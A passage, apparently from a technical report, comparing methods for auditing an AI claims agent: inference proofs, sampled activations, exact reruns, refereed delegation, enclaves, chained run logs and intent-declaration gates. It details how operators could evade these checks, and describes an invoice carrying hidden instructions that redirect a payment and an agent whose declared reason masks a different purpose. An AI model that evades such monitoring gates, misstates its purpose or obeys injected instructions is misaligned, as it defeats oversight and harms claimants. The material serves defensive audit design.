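The table's results come from very different models and hardware, so they don't show that FlashProve is twice as fast as Attestable's prover or that zkAgent outperforms DeepProve. Attestable's model has more than 100 times as many weights as the larger of DeepProve's two, and it ran on a GPU instead of a CPU server.

Proving rates also depend on how many requests the prover handles at once. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 111 tokens a second for a batch of 24 requests but 17 for a single request. Longer sequences also take more time per token, because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the length. Sable proves four sequences of 4,096 tokens in 253 seconds but takes 398 seconds for one sequence of 16,384, the same total number of tokens.

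The proofs also establish different things. FlashProve hides the model's weights, but Sable doesn't. Sable covers every token the model generates, while a FlashProve proof by default checks only the token that follows the text. The systems differ in security level and in how coarsely they round the model's numbers.

Even the same system can run at quite different speeds in different tests. Xia and colleagues ran the public version of zkLLM on a model with 7 billion weights. Their measurements imply about 25 minutes for a 2,048-token prompt, nearly twice the time that zkLLM's developers reported for a 13-billion-weight model. For DeepProve, they matched the original setup more closely and got 57 tokens a minute, compared with the 64 its developers reported.

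### Where the time goes

With a 1,024-token prompt, Xia and colleagues' zkLLM proof took 33.6 seconds, 341 times as long as the ordinary computation. The proof covers only one of the model's layers. If the others take equally long, proving all 32 layers takes about 18 minutes.

Doubling the prompt to 2,048 tokens raised the time per layer by only 42%, to 47.8 seconds, and the slowdown fell to 249 times. This is probably because some of the work depends on the weights and not on the length of the prompt. The effect was clearest when the team proved steps of fine-tuning, which is extra training on an existing model. For a model with 7 billion weights, opening the weight commitment took about 11.5 seconds at every length from 64 to 2,048 tokens, while the time to open the intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds.

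How proving time divides among the steps depends on the system and the sequence length. For zkLLM at 1,024 tokens, opening commitments took 36% of the time, and recomputing the model's intermediate values in the proof's number system took about 32%. At 2,048 tokens, opening commitments fell to 26% and recomputing rose to 44%. Lookups took 27–39% of the time in the fine-tuning proofs. In DeepProve, making the commitments took 18–25% and opening them took 5–9%. Another prover, tested on a single transformer block, spent 80–85% of its time on sumchecks.

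Because proving time is spread across several steps, speeding up one of them has a limited effect. If opening commitments took no time, the 1,024-token zkLLM proof would be only about 1.6 times faster. The team also tried four software changes to zkLLM. Some helped and others made things worse, and the total time went from 29.1 seconds to 29.0.

Lack of memory can make a proof impossible. DeepProve needed 60 gigabytes of main memory to prove 64 tokens on a model with only 270 million weights, and 260 gigabytes for 1,024 tokens. The team couldn't get it to run a 7-billion-weight model in any configuration. FlashProve handles a far larger model with about 290 gigabytes of main memory and one 80-gigabyte GPU, because it loads the weights one layer at a time.

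Committing to the weights is also slow, but the insurer does it only once. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes, and the commitment then covers roughly 16 million requests. The number of requests is limited because each proof uses up some of the randomness that hides the weights. Sable's commitment has no such limit because it doesn't hide the weights.

### Proofs that miss the model

A fast proof is useless to the auditor if it isn't tied to the right weights. When Xia and colleagues changed the model's weights in the version of zkLLM they had modified for their tests, the proof still verified, because the code didn't link the weight values to the claim. The fault was in the code, not the underlying method, but an insurer using such software could commit to one model and run another.

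Even when the link is sound, an operator can design weights that make a large model do no more than a much smaller one, for example by having most layers pass their input along unchanged. The operator can then run the small model with less compute, and the proofs still pass because both models give the same output. Xia and colleagues therefore warn that a valid proof doesn't show that the operator ran a large model.

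If the insurer uses a public model, the auditor can rule this out, because anyone can recompute the commitment from the published weights and check that it matches Sable's. If the model is secret, the auditor has to test how well the committed model decides fresh cases. That is probably the better test, since claimants care how well the model decides, not how large it is.

Software errors are another risk. Anthropic's team wrote machine-checked proofs that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the machine-checked protocol and the running code all match.

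### A 20,000-token run of the claims agent

Suppose the agent's work on the carpet claim comes to 20,000 tokens, including the policy wording, the plumber's invoice, the tool results and everything the model writes. Two of the reported rates give very different estimates:

```
DeepProve, Gemma 3 (270 million weights):  20,000 / 86 per minute ≈ 233 minutes
Attestable, Gemma 4 (31 billion weights):  20,000 / 53 per second ≈ 377 seconds
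```

That is nearly four hours on a CPU server for a model that is probably too weak for the job, or just over six minutes on a GPU for one that might manage it. Both estimates make several assumptions:

- The claims agent uses the same model and hardware as the published test.
- The rate stays the same at 20,000 tokens. It would probably fall, because attention costs more in longer texts.
- The prover can handle a text that long. Attestable's limit is about 16,000 tokens, so this run doesn't fit.
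- The run is one continuous text, and the prover counts each token once. An agent that makes five separate calls, rereading everything so far and adding 4,000 tokens each time, processes 60,000 tokens in total. Proving each call separately would take about three times as long.
- The estimate leaves out the one-time commitment to the weights and any proof that the tools returned genuine results.

At FlashProve's rate, proving the run would take about three minutes, but FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request. The insurer can't simply split the run into 20 pieces, because the model would then process the invoice without the policy wording and might produce a different decision.

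The insurer could instead design the agent to make short, separate calls. One call might check whether the policy is active, and another might compare the invoice with the relevant clause. Five calls of up to 4,096 tokens each would fit within Sable's measured range. Proving each call would take 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents, Solberg's estimate at public GPU prices, so proving all five would take just under eight minutes on one GPU and cost 32 cents.

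### Every claim or only the challenged ones

The same figures show what the insurer would save by proving only the 300 claims that the auditor challenges each month, instead of all 10,000:

| Per month | All 10,000 claims | 300 challenged claims |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 50,000 | 1,500 |
| GPU time | 1,285 hours | 39 hours |
| Cost of proving | $3,200 | $96 |
| Size of the proofs | 7.1 terabytes | 0.2 terabytes |
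| Checking time on one processor core | 264 hours | 8 hours |

Neither cost is large for an insurer handling claims of around $400, but the difference matters more for services that earn very little per request. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model, so proving everything would raise a provider's computing costs more than fortyfold. Proving a random 3% would slightly more than double them.

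Proving the model's computation for every claim protects individual claimants better than 300 random checks do. It would almost certainly expose a single claim sent to a cheaper model, which the random checks would usually miss. It would also remove the need for very large penalties. But a claimant who complains can get a proof under either approach.

Solberg warns that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a private model's weights. An insurer that proved every claim would pass that number in 12 days, and one that proved only challenged claims would pass it in about 13 months. Since proving fewer claims only delays the exposure, a private model needs a zero-knowledge system.

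Proving later also requires the insurer to keep the right data. Xia and colleagues list "commit first, prove later" among the field's open problems, partly because a provider has to decide which intermediate values to store. With an exact integer model, the insurer can keep only the inputs, the seed and the output, all of which it has already committed to, and recompute everything else if the auditor challenges the claim.

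It still has to use the integer model for every claim, because it doesn't know which ones the auditor will pick and may be unable to prove a reply that came from the floating-point version. Proving only the challenged claims saves computing time, but all 10,000 claimants get the slightly less accurate model.

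## Cheaper checks: sampled traces, re-execution and attested hardware

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the run it covers, and the insurer can produce one only for an integer model. Three other methods take less time, but each relies on an assumption that a proof doesn't need. The auditor can check a random sample of the model's intermediate values, which works if cheating makes many of those values wrong. Someone else can run the model again, which requires access to the weights. Or a chip can sign a report of the program it ran, but then the auditor has to trust the chip and its maker.

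### Random paths through a network

Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes in each layer, mostly from weighted sums of the numbers in the layer before. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, propose checking a few of these sums instead of proving all of them. For the carpet claim, their protocol would work like this:

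1. Before any claims arrive, the insurer publishes a Merkle root that commits it to the model's weights.
2. It runs the model on the claim, keeps every activation, and sends the auditor the output and a second Merkle root that covers the activations.
3. The auditor sends a random challenge, which determines a path through the network. The path starts at a random activation in the output layer, moves to a random one among those that feed into it, and continues until it reaches the input.
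4. The insurer opens every activation on the path, all the activations that feed into them, and the weights in between.
5. The auditor recomputes each activation on the path and accepts only if they all match.

A tiny network shows why the auditor follows a path instead of checking isolated activations:

```
inputs:   x1 = 2               x2 = 1
layer 1:  h1 = x1 + x2 = 3     h2 = x1 − x2 = 1
output:   y  = 2×h1 − h2 = 5
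```

Suppose the insurer wants the output to be 9. If it changes only y, checking any path will reveal the lie, because every path starts at y. It can instead claim that h1 is 5, which is consistent with y = 2 × 5 − 1 = 9. The error is now in h1, which should be 3 given the inputs 2 and 1. The insurer can't move the error back to the inputs, because the auditor knows them. A random path goes through h1 half the time, while checking one of the three activations at random would find the error only a third of the time.

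The difference grows with the number of layers. If a network has 100 equally wide layers and one false activation, a random path is 100 times as likely to find it as a single random check. Anchuri and colleagues also found that when two models give different outputs, their activations usually differ noticeably only in the later layers. A random check in an early layer would therefore probably miss the difference, but a path crosses every layer, including the later ones.

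They compared their protocol with zkLLM on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, using one RTX 3090 GPU:

| | zkLLM | Random path |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's extra work | 388.3 s to prove | 5.8 ms to commit |
| Size of the proof | 183 kB | 1.7 MB |
| Auditor's work | 2.36 s | 12.4 ms |

The 1.7 megabytes cover only the activations. An auditor who doesn't have the model also needs the weights along the path, which brings the total to about 3.4 megabytes. Newer provers are much faster than zkLLM, but none comes close to 5.8 milliseconds.

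### What a random path can catch

The faster check gives a weaker guarantee, which Anchuri and colleagues call other-model soundness. It covers the case where a server runs a substantially different model and commits to the activations that model actually produced. As evidence, they compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with its base version. Their weights differ by only about 5% on average. Across 25 texts, the average gap between the two models' activations grew from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last.

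They also tried to forge activations that would support a false output. In one attack, they swapped the scores of the most and least likely next tokens, then searched for activations that would produce the swapped scores. Over millions of paths, neither this attack nor a more direct one produced activations close to those of an honest run.

These results are only indirect evidence that the auditor would catch a forger. The experiments measured how far the forged activations were from the honest ones, but the auditor doesn't have the honest ones. It can check only whether each claimed activation follows from the claimed activations before it. In the tiny network, the false output of 9 is 4 away from the true value, yet it passes the auditor's check once the insurer has changed h1.

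Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that security against a server that forges its activations freely is still an open problem for language models. If the server changes a single activation in a layer of width N, one random path has at most a 1/N chance of hitting it. For a layer 4,096 wide, that is 0.024%, so the auditor would need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of catching the change. At 3.4 megabytes each, those paths would total about 42 gigabytes, three times the size of the model itself.

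Checking random paths is therefore much better at catching an insurer that has sent thousands of claims to a cheaper model than at finding one altered decision. Each audit also exposes some of the model's weights. Anchuri and colleagues suggest hiding these with a zero-knowledge proof that covers only the path, which should still take far less computation than proving the whole run. The auditor also has to send its challenges live or take them from a public source, so that the insurer can't keep retrying until it gets a path that misses the error.

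### Checking a whole layer with Freivalds' method

With an integer model, Freivalds' check can find a single false number without thousands of paths. Suppose a layer multiplies a list of 4,096 activations, x, by a weight matrix W to get a new list, y. The auditor picks a random list r and computes s = Wr once. For each claim, it then checks that:

```
x · s = y · r
```

This takes 8,192 multiplications instead of the 16.8 million needed to compute y. The auditor can use the same r for many claims, as long as the insurer never learns it.

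This method reduces the auditor's computation, but not the data it needs. The auditor must receive the weights at least once and all the activations, not just those along a path. In the Llama-2-7B test, which used 64 tokens, the activations would be about 100 megabytes. The auditor must also itself recompute functions such as ReLU, and use a fresh check wherever the model multiplies activations by other activations. With a floating-point model, rounding makes the two sides slightly unequal even when the insurer is honest, so the auditor has to allow a tolerance, and a change small enough to fall within it could go undetected.

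### Smaller commitments and looser checks

Other schemes accept a tolerance and work with ordinary floating-point models. In *TensorCommitments*, the server commits to the activations of every block of layers. The auditor selects some layers, asks for some of their activations, and recomputes them from the weights. With a 13-billion-parameter model, this adds 0.97% to the server's time, and the auditor's work takes 12 milliseconds without a GPU. The scheme detected 96% of the attacks in its developers' tests. It misses changes in layers that the auditor doesn't select and changes smaller than the tolerance.

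It also depends on elliptic curves and on a one-time setup that uses secret numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could open a commitment to false activations, so someone other than the insurer has to run the setup.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) commits to much less data. For every 32 tokens, the server takes the 128 largest activations from the last layer and stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial, using only 258 bytes. Large activations are the best to compare because rounding differences hardly affect them, whereas a small activation can be zero on one machine and nonzero on another.

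The auditor then reruns the model and compares the results. This is up to 100 times faster than the original run because it takes only one pass over the finished text. In tests on thousands of responses, *TOPLOC* detected every change of model or prompt and every switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It raised no false alarms, even when the server and the auditor used different GPUs. It can't reliably distinguish 16-bit from 8-bit numbers because the difference is small. *TOPLOC*'s detection rate fell to 83% when *TensorCommitments* tested it against attacks designed to leave the last layer nearly unchanged.

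A more serious gap is that *TOPLOC* doesn't check how the server chose each token. An insurer could have a small model write the carpet referral, then run the declared model over it once to produce genuine activations. Ong and colleagues leave this problem to future work. The shared random seed described earlier would help, because an auditor that reruns the model could use the token scores and the seed to work out which token the model should have picked at each step. In a few cases, rounding differences would still leave the correct token uncertain.

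Guo and colleagues have the server commit to the scores behind each token, which takes about 1 kilobyte per token and slows the service by 1% or less. In an audit, a trusted program recomputes the scores from the same text with 32-bit numbers and measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, the distance was above 0.1 for:

- 0.017% of tokens when the server honestly used 16-bit numbers
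- 1.7% when it switched to 8-bit numbers
- 11% when it used the 8-billion-weight version instead

The auditor flags a response if too many of its tokens are above the threshold. Across four models and three sets of questions, this test caught between 1.3% and 10.3% of responses computed with 8-bit numbers. When the server had swapped in a smaller model, the test caught between 42% and 99% of responses. Guo and colleagues estimate from a fitted statistical model that fewer than 1 in 100,000 honest responses would be flagged. They couldn't measure the rate directly because they tested only a few thousand responses and none of the honest ones were flagged.

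These rates are high enough to expose widespread cheating but too low to settle a dispute over one claim.

### Why the same model gives different bits

All these tolerances exist because of rounding. If the auditor could reproduce the insurer's numbers exactly, it wouldn't need a tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that exact reproduction is usually possible.

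The rounding depends on the order of the additions, and part of that order is built into the chip. An A100 GPU adds products in groups of eight for one common number format, and other generations of chip group them differently. Software then combines the groups in an order that depends on the size of the matrices, which depends on the batch size, the number of requests the GPU is handling together. GPUs also use built-in approximations for functions such as exponentials, and these vary between generations.

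None of this is random. Cankaya ran two widely used inference programs on rented GPUs, without modifying them or turning on any special settings. Repeated runs matched bit for bit as long as these stayed the same:

- the GPU model
- the versions of the software
- the number format of the weights
- the number of GPUs sharing each layer
- the batch size

Different cards of the same GPU model also gave identical results. The exception was some software for models with integer weights, which lets parts of the GPU add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. One such model, Qwen 3 8B, gave different results from run to run until Cankaya switched to another routine for the same calculation.

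Most of these settings rarely change, but the batch size can change from moment to moment. The insurer therefore has to record it for each pass through the model, as one whole number. The content of the other requests in the batch never affected the result, so the auditor could rerun the carpet claim without seeing any other customer's file.

The auditor doesn't need the same kind of GPU. Cankaya wrote a CPU program that reproduces the rounding of four NVIDIA GPUs, the L40, L40S, A100 and H100. For the exponential function, it looks up the GPU's result in a 4-gigabyte table covering every 32-bit input. Most of the tests ran single blocks of a model with 4 billion weights, but one ran a full pass through all 36 layers.

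### What an exact rerun is worth

Cankaya's main concern is agreements between rival countries to limit AI development. A country could cheat by hiding messages in what looks like rounding noise, or by running undeclared requests alongside declared ones. If inspectors can predict every bit, there is no noise to hide messages in, and undeclared requests would show up as a different batch size wherever batch size affects the rounding. For prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size often didn't affect the rounding when the model was only reading the text.

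In the claims audit, exact reruns let the insurer keep serving customers with its floating-point model instead of switching to an integer model, and the auditor still gets a pass or fail.

However, an exact rerun loses most of *TOPLOC*'s speed. Processing a text in one pass gives different rounding from generating it token by token, so the auditor has to repeat the slower token-by-token generation. The auditor also needs the model's weights. If the model is secret, the auditor could do the rerun on the insurer's premises, but would then need some assurance that the insurer hadn't tampered with the machine.

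Another option is software that always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. Cankaya cites one implementation that made the model about 20% slower, while the AI developer DeepSeek reports very little slowdown from its own version.

### Two servers and a referee

An auditor that can't run the model could pay a second company to run it. If the two companies' results match, the auditor accepts them. If they differ, the auditor has to find out which one is wrong without running the model. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed a method for this called refereed delegation. It relies on the fact that two computations that start the same and end differently must have a first step where they differ.

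Suppose the computation has a million steps. Each server commits to its state after every step. They agree at step 0 and disagree at step 1,000,000, so the referee asks both to open the state halfway between. If they agree there, the first difference comes later, and if they disagree, it comes at that step or earlier. Either way, half the steps are left. If the servers first differ at step 700,001, the search begins like this:

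```
round 1:  step 500,000   same        → look between 500,000 and 1,000,000
round 2:  step 750,000   different   → look between 500,000 and 750,000
round 3:  step 625,000   same        → look between 625,000 and 750,000
round 4:  step 687,500   same        → look between 687,500 and 750,000
round 5:  step 718,750   different   → look between 687,500 and 718,750
```

After 20 rounds, only one step is left, because 2^20 is just over a million. The servers agree on the state before step 700,001 and disagree on the state after it. The referee runs that one step and sees who is wrong. A billion steps would take 30 rounds.

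Anchuri and colleagues adapt this to neural networks by treating each activation as a step. The two servers might agree on one activation by chance after disagreeing on an earlier one, which would send the search the wrong way. To prevent this, each server commits to every activation together with a hash of all the activations before it. If the servers agree on one of these pairs, they also agree on every earlier activation.

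*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a version built mainly for training, though it also works for inference. Saving a large model's state after every training step would take too much time and storage, so each server saves a limited number of checkpoints and recomputes the steps in between only if there is a dispute. With 100 checkpoints, it repeats about 1% of the training. The servers send the hashes of all their checkpoints at once instead of halving the range each round. At 100 hashes a round, they can find the disputed step among a million in three rounds instead of 20.

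After finding the training step where the servers first differ, the referee compares the operations within that step, such as individual matrix multiplications. It then recomputes only the first operation that differs, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

This is fair only if honest servers always get identical results. Otherwise two honest companies with different GPUs would end up in a dispute, and the referee would find one of them guilty. *Verde* therefore comes with RepOps, a library that makes every GPU do its floating-point operations in the same order. RepOps adds less than 30% to the time for large matrix multiplications and about 60% for running or training a version of Llama 3 with 1 billion weights.

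Two servers that are each 60% slower use 3.2 times as much compute time as a single ordinary run. Arun and colleagues compared this kind of overhead with proofs that take at least 10,000 times as much compute time as the computation itself. Sable has since narrowed the gap, but refereed delegation still uses less than a tenth as much. If the servers use the same kind of GPU, they could also avoid the slowdown by recording their settings, as Cankaya suggests.

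The method guarantees the right result only if at least one server is honest. If both servers report the same false result, there is no dispute. If they report different false results, the referee rejects one and accepts the other. The insurer therefore shouldn't choose the second server. An organization acting for claimants would be a better choice, but it would need a copy of the model. Debate between AI models, which a later section covers, is similar, with a human judge as the referee.

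### Reports signed by a chip

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The chip can then sign a report about the program, a process called attestation. The report contains:

- a hash of the program in the enclave
- details of the chip and its internal software
- a short piece of data from the program, such as a hash of the model's weights, the input and the output, together with a random number from the auditor to show that the report is new

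The chip signs with a key that the auditor can trace back to the manufacturer. The auditor checks the signature and compares the program's hash with the approved program's hash, which takes a fraction of a second. The insurer can keep its weights secret and use an ordinary floating-point model.

The cost to the insurer is also low. Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of about 20% for language models on NVIDIA's H100, one of the few GPUs that support enclaves. They point out that companies using other AI chips, such as Google's or Amazon's, would have to redesign their systems.

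Their own prototype avoids this by running only the audits in an enclave, on an ordinary processor with Intel TDX. An audit takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original run on GPUs. That is acceptable for a service that audits fewer than 1 in 100,000 requests. But if the auditor challenged 3% of the insurer's claims, the audits would take 12 to 27 times as long as the original runs for all the month's claims. Sable's proofs are now faster than these audits and don't require trust in a chip.

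With an enclave, the auditor relies on the manufacturer to design the chip well, protect its signing keys and refuse to sign false reports. The auditor also relies on the insurer being unable to break into its own hardware. The insurer is the party under audit, but it owns the machine and can spend as long as it likes attacking the chip. If it extracts the chip's signing key, it can sign reports for programs that never ran, and they will look genuine until the manufacturer finds out and revokes the key. Researchers have extracted such keys from earlier enclaves. A cryptographic proof doesn't have this weakness, because its soundness doesn't depend on the security of the insurer's hardware.

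Attestation signatures also generally rely on elliptic curves, so this year's doubts about 256-bit curves apply to them as well.

### Choosing a method

If the insurer uses a public model, an exact rerun is probably the best way to check a challenged claim. The insurer only has to record its settings, and the auditor gets a definite answer about that claim. With a secret model, the insurer could prove the challenged claims in zero knowledge, or run everything in GPU enclaves if the auditor is willing to trust the manufacturer. Sampling is most useful as a continuous, low-compute check for a large-scale switch to another model.

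| Method | What it assumes | Cost to the insurer | Cost to the auditor | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof (Sable) | Sound cryptography and code; an integer model | 41–50 times the run | 19 s for 4,096 tokens | The declared model produced this output |
| Random path (Anchuri and colleagues) | A different model gives different activations, and the insurer doesn't forge them | 5.8 ms to commit | 12 ms and 3.4 MB of data | Likely to catch a substantially different model |
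| Selected layers (*TensorCommitments*) | An honest setup; secure elliptic curves; cheating that affects the layers checked | 0.97% of the run | 12 ms | Caught 96% of test attacks |
| Largest activations (*TOPLOC*) | The auditor has the weights | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | One pass through the model on a GPU | Catches most changes of model or prompt, but not text that a cheaper model wrote |
| Token scores (Guo and colleagues) | Cheating on at least 10% of requests; a trusted way to recompute the scores | 1% or less, plus 400–900 times the run for each audit | About 3,000 audits | Catches widespread cheating, but not a single case |
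| Exact rerun (Cankaya) | The auditor has the weights, the settings, and a matching GPU or an emulator | One number per pass | A full rerun | An exact answer for each claim rerun |
| Refereed delegation (Arun and colleagues) | At least one of two servers is honest | Two runs, each about 60% slower | One operation per dispute | The correct result, if the assumption holds |
| GPU enclave | A trustworthy manufacturer and an unbroken chip | About 20% | Checking a signature | The approved program produced this output, if the assumption holds |

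## Binding an agent's whole run, including its tools and inputs

The methods so far check that the declared model produced a given output from a given input in a single call. The agent that handled the carpet claim called its model several times, and between calls the harness determined the model's next input. Suppose the harness added the line "treat leaks of unknown cause as slow" to the last prompt. The declared model would run on that prompt and refer the claim. A proof of the call would still verify, because it covers whatever input the harness supplied.

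An agent's decision depends on at least five things besides the model:

- the harness
- the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions for every call
- memory, such as notes the agent kept from earlier claims
- tool results, such as the policy wording and the text of the invoice
- instructions from people, such as a claims handler's comment on the file

If S is the agent's state, meaning everything it has accumulated so far, one step of a run looks like this:

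```
prompt = Build(S)                        the harness assembles the prompt
reply  = f(w, prompt, s)                 the model runs
new S  = Update(S, reply, tool result)   the harness adds what came back
```

Proofs and reruns of the model cover only the second line. Build and Update are ordinary programs that take milliseconds, so the auditor can rerun them if the insurer has committed to their code. Tool results are harder to check because they come from outside the program.

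### A log in which each step fixes the earlier ones

In a chained run log, each state commits to the one before it. The harness makes a hash commitment c to the record of each step, with a new random value each time, and hashes it together with the previous state. For three steps of the carpet claim:

```
h0 = H(c0)         c0: model, rule, prompt, program, claim form
h1 = H(h0 ‖ c1)    c1: looked up the policy → active, covers sudden leaks only
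h2 = H(h1 ‖ c2)    c2: read the invoice → slow leak
h3 = H(h2 ‖ c3)    c3: referred the claim, reason "slow leak", end of run
```

The insurer sends h3 to the auditor when the run ends. If the insurer later edits the invoice text, c2 changes, and so do h2 and h3. Removing a step or swapping two also changes h3. To open only step 2, the insurer reveals that record, its random value, h1 and c3. The auditor recomputes c2, h2 and h3 without seeing the other records.

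The chain doesn't stop the insurer from deleting its last steps. Suppose the agent noticed a second invoice in a fourth step and withdrew the referral. The insurer could delete that step and submit h3. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out that a chain missing its newest entries still verifies, because every remaining link is intact. If the insurer has to send each 32-byte state to the auditor as soon as the step finishes, it can't drop a step it has already reported.

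### VET: a proof method for each component

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the host, the company running the agent, is the adversary. The host may replace the model, change inputs, invent outputs or show only the outputs it likes. VET stands for Verifiable Execution Traces.

Its central object is an agent identity document, which describes each component of the agent and gives a way to verify that component's work. The sample document describes a trading agent that uses GPT-4o through OpenAI's web service. A named third party attests to the connection, and a committee of seven computers attests to the price feed. The document also contains hashes of the small programs that build each request and read each reply. The agent's identity is the hash of the whole document, so changing any component produces a different agent.

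To check an output, the verifier checks each component's proof and then checks that the pieces form one consistent transcript. Grigor and colleagues prove that the combination is sound if every component's proof is sound. The guarantee fails against an adversary who can break any one of the component proofs, so an agent with a cryptographic proof for its model and an enclave for its tools is vulnerable to anyone who can break the enclave.

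Many agents rent their model from a provider that produces no proofs. For these agents, VET proves what passed over the connection. Web services use TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses. The server first proves its identity with a certificate, and then the two sides agree on secret session keys, which they use to encrypt and authenticate everything they send. Because both sides have the same keys, the client could write a reply itself and authenticate it, so the client's own copy of the conversation doesn't prove what the server sent.

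VET therefore adds a notary. The client and the notary jointly run the client's side of the connection, so neither can complete it alone, but only the client can read the messages. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the transcript, and the client can later reveal all or part of it. An insurer shouldn't run its own notary, because the insurer could then sign conversations that never happened.

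A call to Claude Haiku 4.5 with a 500-byte request and a reply of about 1 kilobyte took 1.8 seconds directly and 2.5 seconds with a notary. The notarized call took 6.6 seconds by the 32nd message, because each request repeats the conversation so far. Routing the call through an enclave that signs what it forwards added at most about 20% to the time, but the enclave handles the messages in plain text. The trading agent uses this faster method for public prices and the notary for its model calls.

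Notaries also limit the length of a conversation. The ones that Grigor and colleagues ran allowed 64 kilobytes in each direction per session. The 20,000-token carpet run would be roughly 80 kilobytes of text, so the insurer would again have to split the work into shorter calls.

VET also assumes that outside services behave as specified. A notarized transcript shows that a reply came from the provider's server, but a provider that secretly serves a smaller model would still pass verification.

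### Binding Agent ID: a proof for each turn

In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) aim to tie an agent's actions to a person who is liable for them. They argue that a signing key isn't enough, because anyone who steals it can run different code and sign the outputs. They therefore build the agent's identity from a commitment to its program, a hash of its configuration and its owner's identifier, and register it on a blockchain.

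The agent's program runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which can prove the execution of ordinary software without a hand-built circuit. The first proof shows that the operator's face matches a stored template, and the second shows that the configuration matches the registered one. After that, the agent produces a proof for each turn.

Lin and colleagues have each turn's proof include a check of the previous turn's proof, so if the last proof is valid, all the earlier turns are valid and in order. Separate proofs would each show that some starting state led to some new state, but not that the starting state came from the previous turn. A host could then repeat a turn, or leave out the one in which the agent asked for authorization to pay. The method works like the chained log, except that each link also proves that the program ran correctly.

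On a laptop, each turn took 38 to 40 seconds to prove, although running the program took less than 20 milliseconds. Proving a three-turn run, including the two opening proofs, took just under three minutes. Checking the proof took 43 milliseconds after one turn and 93 after three. In the design, proofs have a constant size, but the measured ones grew by about 250 kilobytes a turn.

These times don't include proving the language model, which Lin and colleagues treat as a remote service. To show that a reply came from that service, they use zkTLS, a family of methods for proving facts about a TLS connection while keeping the rest of it secret. In their version, the proof for each turn shows that:

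1. the server's certificate is valid and belongs to the named service
2. the session keys follow correctly from the opening exchange
3. the encrypted reply decrypts to certain data, and its authentication tag is correct
4. the data matches a published hash, and the agent's program used it to produce the output

As Lin and colleagues describe the scheme, the host makes the TLS connection and gives the session keys to the prover. With those keys, a dishonest host could encrypt a reply of its own, compute a correct tag and pass all four checks. This contradicts their argument that a host would have to break TLS to forge a reply. The scheme needs a notary like VET's, or an independent proxy that records the encrypted traffic as it passes.

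### Genuine data can still be false

Even a sound zkTLS proof shows only where data came from. If a weather service wrongly reports a dry night, the proof shows only that the service reported it. zkTLS can also produce a valid proof for a forged invoice on a plumber's website or a web page with hidden instructions for the agent.

For the carpet claim, the most important sources are the insurer's own policy database and document store. The insurer holds the certificates for those servers and can make them return anything, so a commitment to the policy wording made before the claim arrived is much better evidence than a proof of the connection.

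Data can also be out of date. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that VET doesn't stop a host from reusing an old proof, so an insurer could present last month's "policy lapsed" reply even though the customer has since paid. The auditor could prevent this by supplying a new random number to include in each request, if the service repeats the number in its reply.

### Declared intent as a commitment

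An agent can also commit to what it is about to do. Before each action, it states the action and its reason. A separate program, the gate, records the statement and compares it with the tool call. If the two differ, the gate blocks the call.

In 2026, several authors proposed formats for such records in Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The drafts discussed here are individual submissions, not standards, and each lapses after six months unless its author renews it.

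The most detailed of them, *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), requires a form for every action. The agent names the action, the goal, the kind of reason (for example a rule, an inference or a human instruction), its confidence, and whether a person should decide. The gate signs and logs the form before it applies the access policy, so a refused action also leaves a record.

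In Sato's example, an agent tries to make a payment. Its first form gives its own inference as the basis, and the policy rejects it. In its second form, the agent explains that the amount is above its limit and asks for a person to approve the payment. After the person approves, the agent submits a third form that gives the instruction as the basis, and the payment goes through. Because the agent chooses these labels itself, a gate that accepts the label "instruction" should also look up the instruction.

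Sato's method for checking the declaration against the action is weak. It compares only the action's name, so a declared payment of $420 would match an actual payment of $4,200. The check also happens after the action. In the May version, a mismatch stops the session until a person reviews it, but in the June version Sato requires only a warning.

A gate for the claims agent should also compare the amount, the recipient and the claim number. The gate itself should then send the call, so that nothing can change after the check. Gupta's signed receipts include a hash of each call's arguments, but his monitors took an average of 12 seconds to detect a deviation, and by then the payment could have gone through.

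| What the agent declares | What it does | Gate's response |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the policyholder $420 | Pays the policyholder $4,200 | Blocks it: wrong amount |
| Pay the policyholder $420 | Pays someone else $420 | Blocks it: wrong recipient |
| Pay the policyholder $420 | Pays $420 on an invoice for $240 | Allows it, unless the gate also reads the invoice |
| Refer the claim because the leak was slow | Refers it because of the postcode | Allows it |
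| Open a neighbour's file to trace the leak | Opens it to collect sales leads | Allows it |

In the last two rows, the action is permitted and matches the declaration. Only the purpose differs, and the gate can't detect that. It might catch a later step, such as an undeclared sales email, but nothing about the file lookup itself is suspicious. Sato concedes this limit under the heading "IDP as Declaration, Not Proof". Whether a declared reason is the real one depends on what happened inside the model.

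The timing of the declaration matters too. If an invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay another account, an agent that reads the invoice before making its declaration may declare the new account and then pay it, so the payment will match the declaration. A declaration made before the agent opens any outside document, such as "pay only the policyholder, and at most $500", would expose the change. Sato's June version is a step toward this, because the gate signs a statement of the expected outcome before the session starts.

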